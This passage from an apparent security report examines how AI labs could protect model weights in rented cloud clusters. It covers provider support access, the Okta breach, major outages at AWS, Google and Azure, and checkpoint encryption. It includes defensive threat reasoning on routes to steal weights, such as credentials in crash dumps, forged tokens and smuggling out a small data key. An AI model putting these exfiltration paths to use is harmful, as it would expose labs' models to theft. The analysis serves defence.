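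A lab that runs its own orchestrator has the most control and leaves fewer outsiders with a way in. The provider's ordinary control plane still starts and stops the rented machines, including the ones that run the API server. The lab also has to patch and guard software that a large AWS team would otherwise look after, so EKS could well be safer for a lab with a small infrastructure team. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford the staff, so their decision depends more on how well the provider isolates its shared management services, which the provider knows far more about than they do.

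HyperPod's extra convenience is harder to justify when the cluster holds frontier model weights. A lab that can write its own scheduler can probably write its own repair software too, which would let it choose what evidence to require before a server joins the cluster.

Whoever runs the orchestrator should also limit how fast it can change the cluster. In AWS's test, software replaced the operating system image on all 100,000 nodes in about four hours. That speed helps a lab fix a dangerous flaw, but an intruder with the same authority could install a malicious image just as fast. Kubernetes tools already let operators cap how many nodes can change at once. The lab could set a low cap for normal use and require two people to raise it in an emergency.

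## What can the provider's staff and support tools reach?

Software repairs most failures in a large cluster, but the provider's staff still have to replace dead drives and diagnose unfamiliar faults that keep coming back. To do this, they need access to the machines or to data from them. A dishonest employee could misuse that access, and so could an intruder who steals an employee's login or breaks into the system that stores support files.

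### Four reasons for access

Support tickets are the most common reason that staff at Google Cloud ask to see customers' data. On Azure, every ticket gives the support engineer basic information, including attached files, the names and settings of the customer's resources, and the layout of its network. None of this should contain weights, though the network layout would help an intruder plan an attack. The customer can also select an option that lets the support engineer collect more data, which Microsoft says includes virtual machine logs, sign-in records and console screenshots. This access is read-only and ends when the case closes or the customer withdraws it. A lab should decide in advance who may select that option, because one of its own engineers with a stalled training run will be tempted to select it.

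Diagnosing a fault can require a crash dump from a program or the whole operating system. If a server fails while loading its part of a checkpoint, a full dump may contain that part of the weights. Tokens and encryption keys are probably a bigger danger, because they take up only a few kilobytes and may open the storage that holds the complete checkpoint. Microsoft once thought the key used in the 2023 email intrusion had leaked through a crash dump, but it never found such a dump. Disk encryption doesn't protect a dump that the customer sends to support. For Windows machines on Azure, Microsoft tells customers to turn off encryption on a copy of the disk before they retrieve the dump.

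Engineers may also send memory contents without realising it, because support tools often pack many kinds of data into one diagnostic bundle. Microsoft's *Azure Stack Edge support package and device logs* describes such a bundle for an appliance that customers install on their own sites. The bundle can include memory dumps, settings and command output.

Microsoft's automated repair system for Azure takes some kernel dumps without a ticket, as vaybhav_shaw (2025) explains in *Kernel Dump based Online Repair*. When the system detects a problem, it copies memory used by the kernel, the core of the operating system, on the physical server beneath a customer's virtual machine. A program on the server uploads the copy to an analysis service, which identifies the fault so that the repair system can choose a remedy. In one scenario, deciding to move a customer's work took 3 minutes instead of 26.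 A kernel dump normally leaves out the memory of customers' virtual machines, but vaybhav_shaw doesn't say whether Azure's dumps always do.

Emergency recovery may require more direct access. During an outage, staff at Google Cloud can use tools that read customers' data to back it up or restore it. The tools record each access and the engineer's reason for it.

Technicians who repair the hardware have physical access to it. Processor and accelerator memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a faulty GPU returned to the manufacturer shouldn't contain weights. Other chips on a removed board may still hold passwords or network settings. The main concern is broken drives that nobody can wipe, unless they are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. Operators often shred broken drives. The announcements about Rainier and OpenAI's cluster don't cover any of this. A lab could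 ask its provider to destroy failed drives on site and report their serial numbers, then check for missing drives by comparing these with the numbers its own software recorded when the drives were working.

### How providers restrict their own staff

Google gives the fullest account of its internal limits. Employees have no access to customers' data by default, and any access they receive is temporary. They must use a computer that Google manages and checks for updates, encryption and malware, and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough. They must also give a reason, such as a ticket number, which the access tool evaluates. Google says in one passage that nobody can reach customer data without another person's approval, but in another that this approval is needed only "if required by the tools". A lab relying on two-person approval should ask which operations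 are exempt.

Google's engineers also try to avoid giving people direct access. Under what Google calls "Zero Touch", staff use tools that can make only predictable, controlled changes. An engineer might be able to restart a storage server, for example, but not open a command line on it and read the files. This is safer than supervising someone who can type any command, as Microsoft did for the US Defense Department.

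### Digital escorts

The Defense Department requires anyone who works with its most sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft has engineers worldwide, so it hired "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances, to work alongside those who didn't qualify. In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, revealed that some of the engineers were in China and that the escort system had been running for nearly a decade.

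The engineer wrote the commands during an online call, and the escort pasted them into the department's cloud. Escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. An advertisement for the job offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills as a bonus. One escort said a malicious update would certainly be caught eventually, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before it did damage. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort couldn't stop a developer from doing harm but provided "a recording and a witness". He also thought a developer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

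Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests. Insight Global, a contractor with about 50 escorts, said it assessed candidates' technical skills. Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but the security plan ProPublica later obtained didn't mention China or foreign engineers, and described only "escorted access".

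Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within days of the first report. It also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud. ProPublica reported that in September the Pentagon began to require escorts who understand the technology, along with logs of the commands they run. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes a law signed in December that bars anyone in China or other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems. There is no public evidence that an engineer abused the arrangement. The Pentagon investigated, but in July 2026 it still wouldn't tell ProPublica whether it had found anything.

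These rules protect the Pentagon, not commercial customers. A lab normally has no citizenship requirement unless it negotiates one, so engineers abroad might work on its systems without an escort. Microsoft hasn't said in its announcements about OpenAI's clusters who services them or from where. Even with a citizenship requirement, a second person adds little protection if they can't understand what they are approving, and the faults in a frontier cluster are likely to be obscure.

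### The Okta support breach

If a support system contains working credentials, an intruder can use them instead of recruiting an engineer. Okta provides login services to more than 18,000 organisations. To reproduce problems, its support staff often asked customers for HAR files, which record the traffic between a browser and a website. Okta (2023) warned that these files can contain the session tokens of logged-in users.

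In September and October 2023, an intruder had access to Okta support files from 134 customers for almost three weeks and used tokens from the files to take over sessions at five of those customers. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) explains that the intruder used a service account, which is an account meant for software. An employee had saved its password to a personal Google account while using a work laptop, and the intruder probably got it from there. Service accounts usually can't require a second login step, because no person is there to complete it. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2023), argued that Okta should at least have restricted which addresses the account could log in from.

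Customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. The password company 1Password reported suspicious activity the day after it began, but Okta suspected that malware or phishing at 1Password was the cause. Okta's investigators then searched the logs for views of support cases. They missed the downloads for 14 days because the intruder had gone straight to the list of files, which produced a different type of log entry. They found the account only after BeyondTrust, another customer, gave them an IP address the intruder had used.

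Okta apologised, disabled the account and cancelled the exposed tokens. It blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on work laptops, improved its monitoring, and offered customers a setting that makes administrators log in again if their network changes. In late November it announced that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users. Customers in two of its government environments were not affected because they used a separate support system.

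Okta had stressed that its support system was separate from its main service, which the intruder didn't break into. The separation didn't protect the five customers, because the stolen tokens worked on the main service. A lab that sends logs or dumps to its cloud provider faces the same risk. It should remove credentials from files before uploading them, and cancel any that it might have missed. Short-lived tokens also help, since one that expires after an hour won't work for someone who finds the file the next day.

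### When the customer has to approve

On Azure, a lab can also switch on Customer Lockbox, which lets it approve or deny requests from Microsoft's staff to see its data. An engineer who can't fix a problem with standard tools requests more access through an internal system, which may require a manager's approval. If the engineer needs to see customer data, Lockbox then emails the lab's approvers, who can read the support ticket before deciding. The request expires after four days without an answer, and an approval lasts only for the period stated in it. Microsoft lists about 40 services that support Lockbox, including virtual machines, storage and managed Kubernetes.

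A global administrator has to enable Lockbox for the whole tenant, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Without it, Microsoft's own approval is enough for an engineer to get access, a point that Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, makes about Microsoft 365, the company's office software. The lab's approvers sign in through Entra ID, so someone who forged an administrator's identity might be able to approve a request on the lab's behalf, but only if a Microsoft engineer had made one.

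Google's Access Transparency tool gives customers a log of what its staff did with their data, while a second tool, Access Approval, requires the customer's permission before staff can access that data. Each request carries a digital signature, and the customer can revoke access after approving it.

Both companies make exceptions for emergencies. Microsoft doesn't send a Lockbox request when staff must act urgently to restore a service, prevent data loss or investigate a security incident. It says such events are rare and mostly don't require access to customer data. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* says requests may be approved automatically during urgent outages, but these approvals appear in the customer's records. Google turns off automatic approval for customers of two products designed for organisations with strict data-access rules, so a provider can evidently operate without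 this exception. A lab should at least ask for a prompt report of any emergency access, because an attacker could wait for an outage or cause one.

Automated systems are harder to cover. A storage service reads customers' files constantly, and a log that treated every read as staff access would be useless. Google Cloud's log therefore leaves out access by Google's standard automated systems, according to *Access Transparency exclusions*. Google checks that these programs come from code that several people have reviewed, which makes it difficult for one employee to add a program that steals data. But an intruder who took over an approved program might not appear in the log. Microsoft describes Lockbox as a control on requests from engineers, so Microsoft's automated collection of kernel dumps probably doesn't trigger a Lockbox request.

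Legal demands are another exception. They don't trigger a Microsoft Lockbox request, and Google leaves an access out of its log if the law forbids telling the customer.

### AWS's claim that operators have no access

AWS says its staff have no way to read customer data on its Nitro servers. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to the part of the server that AWS controls, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, or read customer data on encrypted drives. Staff maintain the servers through a limited set of commands, none of which returns customer data.

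This makes some repairs harder. If AWS can't diagnose an unusual fault from the outside, it has to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. That may be especially difficult for Rainier, where some faults might appear only when many thousands of chips work together.

AWS hired NCC Group to review the design. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the firm's report, examined seven claims and found that the design fully supported all of them. Besides the lack of operator access, the claims were that staff can't read encrypted network traffic, that every maintenance command must be authorised and logged, and that the servers run only tested, signed software, which employees can't install directly. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing these limits. It also restricts how many machines an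 operator can affect in a given time, so a malicious operator should do no more damage than a small hardware failure.

The firm "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" the claims, according to the English wording quoted by AWS. But the reviewers relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents, and did no practical tests. They also didn't assess the Nitro Cards, the hypervisor, the firmware, the wider EC2 control services or physical security, and they said they couldn't confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. The review is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to keep its staff out, but much weaker evidence that a skilled insider couldn't get in.

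Redford and Kuan concluded that even someone with a Nitro developer's access couldn't insert unauthorised functions, which seems stronger than their method justifies. They based this partly on procedures and partly on employees' incentives, but a bribed or threatened employee has different incentives. The review is also old, since NCC Group finished it in April 2023, months before Amazon announced Trainium2.

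The table compares the three approaches.

| | Microsoft Customer Lockbox | Google's two tools | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Customer approves an engineer's access | Log of staff access, with advance approval if the customer wants it | No route for staff to customer data on the server |
| Emergencies | No request to the customer | Automatic approval possible, with a record | No bypass in the design |
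| Automated systems | Probably no request | Standard systems left out of the log | Servers run only signed software |
| Where it applies | About 40 Azure services | Supported services that the customer selects | EC2 servers and encrypted volumes |

Nitro's protection is the strongest of the three if AWS built it as designed, but it covers the least. A lab's checkpoints may be in a separate storage service, and Anthropic's Kubernetes control plane is another AWS service, so each needs its own assurances. Nitro also doesn't restrict a program that AWS supplies to run inside the customer's operating system, such as HyperPod's health agent.

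### Access below the operating system

Microsoft's list of services covered by Lockbox doesn't include BMCs or network switches. A technician who opened a server's remote console or copied traffic at a switch would probably leave a record with the provider, but the lab might never see it.

Microsoft gives traffic copied from a network device as an example of accidental exposure that doesn't trigger a request. It says such cases rarely reveal "meaningful quantities of customer data", which is plausible for an ordinary cloud. But on an 800-gigabit-per-second link in a training cluster, a full copy of one second's traffic could contain 100 gigabytes, or 2.5% of a four-terabyte model. Engineers usually copy much less, often just the addressing information at the start of each packet.

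AWS logs every Nitro maintenance command, including failed attempts, and monitors the log for suspicious patterns. Its Nitro team manages the log. A lab could ask for a live copy of the entries for the servers it rents and check that each command matched a repair it knew about.

### Exposure through support access

An engineer with an approved request can usually reach one customer's data for a limited time, while a support database or an automated repair system can reach thousands of customers. The Okta intruder used one service account to get files from 134 Okta customers. A lab should therefore worry at least as much about the provider's tools as about its employees.

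Most support data doesn't contain weights, but a credential in a log or dump could let an intruder copy all of them. An engineer with approved access to a storage service might be able to read a checkpoint directly, unless the lab has encrypted it with a key that the provider can't use.

The lab can see ordinary support requests better than most activity on a management network, because the provider's staff may have to ask the lab first. It sees much less when there is an emergency, when an automated system collects the data, or when someone works on the hardware.

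The lab also has more control here than over firmware or signing keys. It can refuse requests, remove secrets from its files, and keep dumps in its own storage until someone has checked them. A lab with enough bargaining power could ask for a small, named support team and a separate support system, like the one that protected Okta's government customers. Slow approvals would leave expensive chips idle, so the lab could approve routine work such as drive replacements in advance and review only the requests that involve reading memory, storage or network traffic.

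## What do large cloud outages show about hidden dependence?

A lab can't ask for limits on a shared system unless it knows its cluster relies on that system. Providers publish little about these dependencies, but large outages reveal some of them. If a component fails and an apparently unrelated service stops within minutes, that service almost certainly needed the component. Services that keep running for hours probably don't need it, at least for the work they were doing.

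Customers learn the details of an outage mainly from the report the provider writes afterwards. AWS promises a public report when, for example, a significant share of control-plane requests fail. It lists 18 such reports since 2011, and at least 11 concern Northern Virginia, which also hosts the control plane for IAM, AWS's identity service. Some concentration there is to be expected, because Northern Virginia is AWS's oldest Region and one of its busiest. The reports cover only dependencies that have already failed badly, and the provider decides how much to explain.

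### Static stability

Engineers call a system statically stable if it keeps doing its current work when the control plane is down, even though nobody can change what it does during that time. A statically stable server already has its programs, settings and network rules, so it doesn't have to fetch them. IAM keeps regional copies of roles and policies for the same reason.

Static stability costs money because spare machines have to be running before anything fails. A service that instead starts extra machines in an emergency needs the control plane when it is least likely to work.

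A small design choice can also undermine it. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a failure on 30 September 2026 that mostly disrupted management operations on Azure's networking services. But some recently upgraded gateways for private connections to Azure also couldn't fetch the configuration they needed from the control plane. Presumably they had no usable copy of their own.

In October 2026 a power failure hit one of the three zones in Google's London Region. Zones are groups of data centres that are supposed to fail separately, but Google Cloud (2026) reported that customers in the other two zones also had trouble. Work from the failed zone moved to them and used up their capacity. Control planes that served the whole Region also kept sending requests to components in the zone without power. The main disruption lasted just over six hours. A lab with a reserved building could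 have the same problem if the building's control plane relies on systems elsewhere.

The London site's backup power also had a hidden shared dependence. Its two controllers were meant to cover for each other, but both ran the same misconfigured logic and read the same sensors, so neither started the generators.

### AWS, 19 and 20 October 2025

DynamoDB is a database that AWS sells to customers and uses inside many of its other services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numeric addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the software that maintained DynamoDB's DNS records deleted the database's address in Northern Virginia.

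One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the latest.
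3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the Region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The other Enactor then deleted all plans much older than its own, including the one now in force.

At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, this removed every numeric address behind DynamoDB's name in the Region. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them manually. The race was possible only because AWS ran more than one Enactor, which it did to make the system more reliable.

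The engineers restored the address at 2:25 am, after 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual and physical machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and keeps it by checking the server's state every few minutes. The checks need DynamoDB, so the leases began to expire. A server without a lease kept running its customer's programs, but EC2 couldn't start anything new on it.

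When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the management machines, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease. New machines could then start, but often without a working network connection, because another system was behind on sending out network settings. That system caught up at 10:36 am, and AWS had lifted its last limits on launches by 1:50 pm. The database's address was missing for less than three hours, but its loss disrupted launches for 14 hours.

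EC2 machines that were already running stayed healthy, as static stability requires. Customers who tried to launch new ones sometimes got an "insufficient capacity" error, even though the hardware was there. A reservation might not have helped, because a lab's reserved servers could presumably lose their leases like any others.

Some of the effects reached beyond Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, many customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management website in other Regions, including those who used their own company's identity system through AWS's global sign-in address. Customers of Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large databases, couldn't run queries with IAM credentials in any Region, because Redshift was looking up users' groups through an IAM interface in Northern Virginia. AWS called this a defect. Customers who logged in with accounts stored in Redshift itself weren't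 affected.

AWS's support site moved to another Region as planned, but a system that supplies account details then began returning invalid data. AWS had designed the site to bypass this system if requests to it failed, but not if it returned wrong data, so the site blocked legitimate customers until 2:40 am. A lab with a cluster in Indiana might have been unable to sign in or open a support case because of a fault in Virginia, even while its training continued normally.

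### Google Cloud, June 2025

A failure at Google Cloud four months earlier had spread much faster. Google attributed it to Service Control, a program that helps check whether each request to Google's services is allowed and within the customer's limits. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reprinted Google's report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Google had added a new check to Service Control on 29 May and released it Region by Region, which is normally a good precaution. But the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy used it, so the gradual release never tested it. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copies such policies around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every Region.

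Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they needed, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists the whole incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

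Google's status page had failed too, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. According to BTW Media, Google said the main failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure resources, which is another point in favour of static stability. But ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services, found that programs could no longer prove their identity to other Google services they needed, such as storage and databases.

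### Two failures at Azure

Azure Front Door receives requests to websites at many locations around the world and passes them to the websites' servers. On 29 October 2025 someone made a faulty change, apparently to a single customer's settings, and many of Front Door's machines could no longer load their configuration. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a safety check should have blocked the change, but a software defect let it through. The outage lasted from 15:41 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to the review reprinted in Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025).

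Microsoft's own services were among those behind Front Door. The Stack counted at least 20 affected Azure services, including identity and access management, the container registry and the Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their resources. Almost two hours into the outage, Microsoft moved the portal off Front Door so that administrators could use it again. A training job's traffic doesn't need to pass through Front Door, but the job's orchestrator may have to download a container from the registry when the job restarts.

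An older failure, in March 2021, affected Azure Active Directory, now called Entra ID. An automated system was removing signing keys that were no longer in use. Microsoft had marked one key "retain" for longer than usual because of a complicated move between clouds. According to Microsoft, the automation ignored the mark and removed the key. Services that check tokens against the published list of keys would have rejected genuine tokens signed with it.

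Customers had trouble logging in from 19:00 UTC on 15 March until 09:25 the next morning, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft explains the cause of yesterday's massive service outage* (2021). Engineers responded by restoring the earlier list. Microsoft's *Notification* names Azure's storage service and Key Vault, where customers keep encryption keys, among the major services that had to recover.

| Outage | Trigger | Spread | Duration | Shared part |
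|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Active Directory, March 2021 | Automation removed a key still in use | Worldwide, as services loaded the new list of keys | 14 h 25 min | Published list of signing keys |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy with blank fields | Worldwide within seconds | Up to 2 h 40 min, longer with lingering effects | Service Control and its policies |
| AWS, October 2025 | Race between two DNS programs | DynamoDB at once, server leases over the next 2.5 hours | 14 h 32 min | DynamoDB in Northern Virginia |
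| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Faulty settings that got past a broken check | Worldwide | 8 h 24 min | Front Door |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Dormant Windows defect under heavy load | Over 80% of gateway servers within two hours | 23 h 50 min | Exchange Online's gateways |

### Did the November 2026 outage reach OpenAI and Anthropic?

The last outage in the table mainly affected Microsoft's office software. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a latent defect in a Windows configuration used by Exchange Online and not found in standard Windows. The defect made the gateway servers that handle Exchange Online's traffic stop responding under heavy load. On 12 November, North American demand was at its peak while planned maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to Exchange's gateways. Microsoft wrote that the servers would have handled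 these conditions without the defect.

Whenever a server failed, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then hit the same defect. An update had introduced it in July. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that Microsoft's load tests missed it because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where it does less harm. The update was also too old for Microsoft's usual methods of quickly undoing a change. (Constantin was describing the preliminary report, which blamed the reduced capacity on an unrelated problem from the day before and not on maintenance.)

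The Microsoft 365 outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's summary of the final report, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) gives the same length, based on the preliminary report.

The affected services included Intune, which companies use to manage their staff's laptops and phones, and Defender, Microsoft's software for detecting malware and intrusions. A company that relied on Defender might have had less warning of an attack that day. But the effect may have been limited to Defender's email protection, which could hardly work without Exchange.

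Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, names OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*, reports a much narrower problem with the Microsoft 365 connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to a user's Microsoft mail and files. Any other program that needed the same mail would have had problems too.

Microsoft's list of 14 affected services doesn't include Entra ID or any Azure service that a training cluster would run on. If the labs' employees use Microsoft's email, they may have lost access to it, which could have slowed repairs but wouldn't have stopped any GPUs from running. So the outage is good evidence that many office products and some security tools share a set of gateways, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's clusters depend on them.

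*Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that US officials looked into this outage and several others that week and ruled out cyberattacks. The officials attributed the outages to companies patching flaws on a much larger scale than before. If they are right, labs can probably expect more outages while AI keeps finding so many flaws.

### A training job during the AWS failure

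AWS's report on its October 2025 outage doesn't mention Project Rainier, and AWS hasn't said which Region manages the cluster. It is unlikely to be Northern Virginia, where the outage occurred, because Rainier's reported sites are in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi. But suppose the same failure hit a Region where a lab was training a model on 2,000 servers.

At 11:48 pm, nothing happens to the job. Its programs are already running, and the accelerators can exchange results without DynamoDB.

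Credentials might be the first difficulty. AWS's token service had errors and delays from 11:51 pm to 1:19 am, and again from 8:31 to 9:59 am. A training program whose credentials expired during one of these periods might need several attempts to save a checkpoint. If they all failed, training could continue, but a later crash would erase more work.

Then a server breaks. At the rate Meta reported, 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, this job would have 4.6 a day. In ByteDance's large jobs, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. If the rest need a different server, the lab would need about 3.6 replacements a day, or 2.07 in the 14 hours when launches were failing or restricted. If failures are independent, the chance of needing at least one is

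1 − e^(−2.07) ≈ 87%.

The job would then stop, unless its software can continue with fewer machines or a request to launch a new one happens to succeed in the later hours of the outage. Once AWS recovered, the job would resume from its last checkpoint, so the lab would lose some hours of expensive computing time but keep the model's weights.

Spare servers would help a great deal. With five already running, the chance of running out of spares falls to about 2%, for 0.25% more hardware. Both percentages rest on failure rates from other companies' GPUs. The spares should also have the job's container stored locally, in case the registry is down.

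Even if a lab has spare machines, the orchestrator has to be able to start the job on them. AWS reported failed container launches and delays in enlarging clusters on EKS from 11:45 pm to 2:20 pm the next day. It didn't distinguish problems on machines already running from problems with new ones, so it is unclear how useful spare machines would have been to a lab on EKS.

Automatic repair can make such an outage worse, as it did for Redshift customers. When a Redshift machine couldn't renew its expired credentials, AWS's automation tried to replace it. EC2 couldn't supply a new machine, so the customer's whole cluster became unavailable while waiting for one. AWS finished restoring these clusters at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB's address returned. A lab's repair software should therefore confirm that a replacement is ready before it removes a suspect server that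 still works.

Inference would probably suffer sooner than training. Users' requests usually arrive through load balancers, which distribute them across many servers. During the AWS outage, faulty health checks repeatedly took healthy machines out of service behind some load balancers, and customers saw connection errors between 5:30 am and 2:09 pm. A lab would also have had trouble adding servers to meet the morning's demand.

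### Could an intruder follow the same path?

The DynamoDB outage shows that EC2 needs DynamoDB to launch machines, so a fault in DynamoDB can block launches across a Region. It also shows roughly how many customers an intruder in DynamoDB could disrupt, but not that the intruder could take over the servers. To copy model weights, the intruder would also have to find data or credentials in DynamoDB, or use it to send other systems false instructions that they accept.

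When DynamoDB's address vanished, other systems got no answer. An intruder who controlled the DNS record could instead send them to the intruder's own machine. That probably wouldn't do much more harm than the accident did, because cloud services normally check the certificate of the machine they connect to, and someone who copies a signed AWS request can only repeat it. Changing EC2's records inside DynamoDB might be more dangerous, if those records determine which customer a server belongs to. AWS hasn't explained whether they do.

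Outages that begin with wrong data are better evidence about security, because they show which systems accept that data without enough checks. Service Control loaded a defective policy in every Region within seconds, so an intruder who could write to the same database might have been able to change limits worldwide just as fast. But the new policies concerned quotas, and a bigger quota doesn't give anyone permission to read a checkpoint. An intruder in Front Door might have a better chance of reading one, because Front Door handles customers' web traffic and often decrypts it, which might let the intruder steal login tokens. The weights themselves shouldn't pass through Front Door when they move between training servers and storage.

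The 2021 Azure failure comes closest to showing a route to the weights. Azure's storage service had trouble after a key disappeared from the published list, which suggests that it used the list to check tokens. If someone had added a key instead, the service would presumably have accepted tokens signed with that key, including forged ones for a lab's training program. How hard it would have been to add a key isn't public, but the 2023 email intrusion showed that forged tokens are a real danger.

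A lab also can't conclude that a layer is safe just because its work continued when that layer failed. The more statically stable a cluster is, the less a lab can learn from an outage about who has power over the cluster. EC2's running machines kept working for hours while the control plane was down, but once it recovered, it could stop or reconfigure them as before. A training job might be unaffected if the management network went down for a day, yet an intruder on that network could attack every server's BMC. Neither the theft of Microsoft's 2016 key nor the Actor-token flaw caused an outage.

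Static stability also has a drawback for security. If a lab discovers a thief reading its checkpoints while IAM's control plane is down, it can't revoke the thief's permissions. Each Region keeps using its copy of the old permissions, so the thief can keep reading. The lab would need another way to cut off access, such as blocking the connection at its own network. It might also have less warning if its monitoring runs on the same cloud, as some of Google's customers learned in June 2025.

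Some measures against outages can weaken security. After the Service Control failure, Google promised to redesign the program so that it "fails open", meaning that requests go through if a check breaks. This is sensible for a usage limit but would be dangerous for a permission check, because an intruder could get in by crashing the check. Google plans to separate Service Control's functions as part of the same change, so it should be able to treat the two kinds of check differently.

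Microsoft's response to an outage in 2021 did more harm. By ceasing to replace its consumer signing keys, it left the 2016 key valid for the intruders of 2023. (That outage involved manual key replacement, so it may not have been the one in March, which Microsoft blamed on automation.)

A lab can look for hidden dependencies before an outage happens. On a small test cluster, it could start a training job, block access to the control plane, the token service and the container registry one at a time, and then shut down a server to see whether the job recovers. This would only show what happens when a shared service doesn't respond. Testing what happens when one returns wrong data would require feeding bad data into a copy of the shared system and watching how other systems react. Only the provider can run that test, so the lab would have to ask for it and for the results.

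## Can a lab keep its weights unreadable to the layers it does not control?

A lab can't find every system its cluster depends on, or replace most of the ones it finds. It can try to make the weights useless to anyone who reaches them through such a system by keeping them encrypted everywhere except inside its own programs. This is fairly easy while the weights are in storage or crossing a network, but much harder while the model is running.

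Encryption at rest protects files on a drive, and encryption in transit protects data on a network. Both are routine. Encryption in use is newer and protects data in the memory of a working computer. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft on cloud computing, calls it a critical advance. Despite its name, it doesn't keep weights encrypted during the calculation itself, because an accelerator needs the decrypted numbers to multiply them. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. Encryption in use can therefore shrink the area where the weights are readable, ideally to the inside of a few chips, but can't eliminate it.

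### One checkpoint and its key

Suppose a lab saves a four-terabyte checkpoint in its provider's storage service. The service typically encrypts the file with a random 32-byte data key. A separate key service encrypts the data key with a main key, and storage keeps the encrypted key next to the file. When someone requests the checkpoint, storage sends the encrypted data key back to the key service, which decrypts it if the requester has permission. Storage then decrypts the file and sends it.

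If the provider holds the main key and sets the rules for its use, any caller with permission to read the file can get it decrypted. Encryption then protects the lab against little more than a stolen drive.

With a customer-managed key, the main key stays in the provider's hardware, but the lab writes the rules for using it, gets a log of each use and can switch it off. An account that can read storage but can't use the key can't decrypt the weights. However, the provider's identity system enforces both the storage rules and the key rules, so a forged token for the training program would probably pass both checks.

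AWS and Google Cloud also let customers keep the main key in a device outside the cloud. The provider's key service then has to call that device to encrypt or decrypt each data key. The lab can refuse all requests at once, which would have helped in the earlier example of a thief reading checkpoints while the identity control plane was down. But if the device relies on the provider to identify the requester, a forged identity still works. The lab also takes on new risks, because nobody can load a checkpoint if the device fails, and the checkpoints can't be recovered if the lab loses the key.

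In all three arrangements the storage service decrypts the checkpoint, and an intruder in that service could read it when it does. A lab can prevent this by encrypting the checkpoint on its own servers before uploading it. The last column of the table applies to a lab that does this and whose key device does not accept the provider's tokens.

| Who tries to get the checkpoint decrypted? | Provider-held key | Customer-managed key | External key | Lab encrypts before upload |
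|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen drive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Account that may read storage only | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Forged token for the training program | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, unless the device wants more evidence | Fails |
| Intruder in the storage service | Succeeds | Succeeds when the lab reads the file | Succeeds when the lab reads the file | Fails |
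| Intruder in the training program | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row is the same throughout because the training program needs the weights, so the lab has to give it the means to read them. An intruder who controls that program can read them too, wherever the main key is kept. The data key is also much easier to smuggle out than the checkpoint. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need 37 days to copy the checkpoint, but the key is only 32 bytes and fits in a single network packet. The thief could then decrypt a copy of the file taken from storage by some other route, even if the lab had since switched off the main key. Using a new data key for every checkpoint limits the loss to one checkpoint, but one is enough to steal a finished model.

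So the lab should worry at least as much about which programs can get the key as about where it keeps the key.

### Releasing the key to a server that has passed a test

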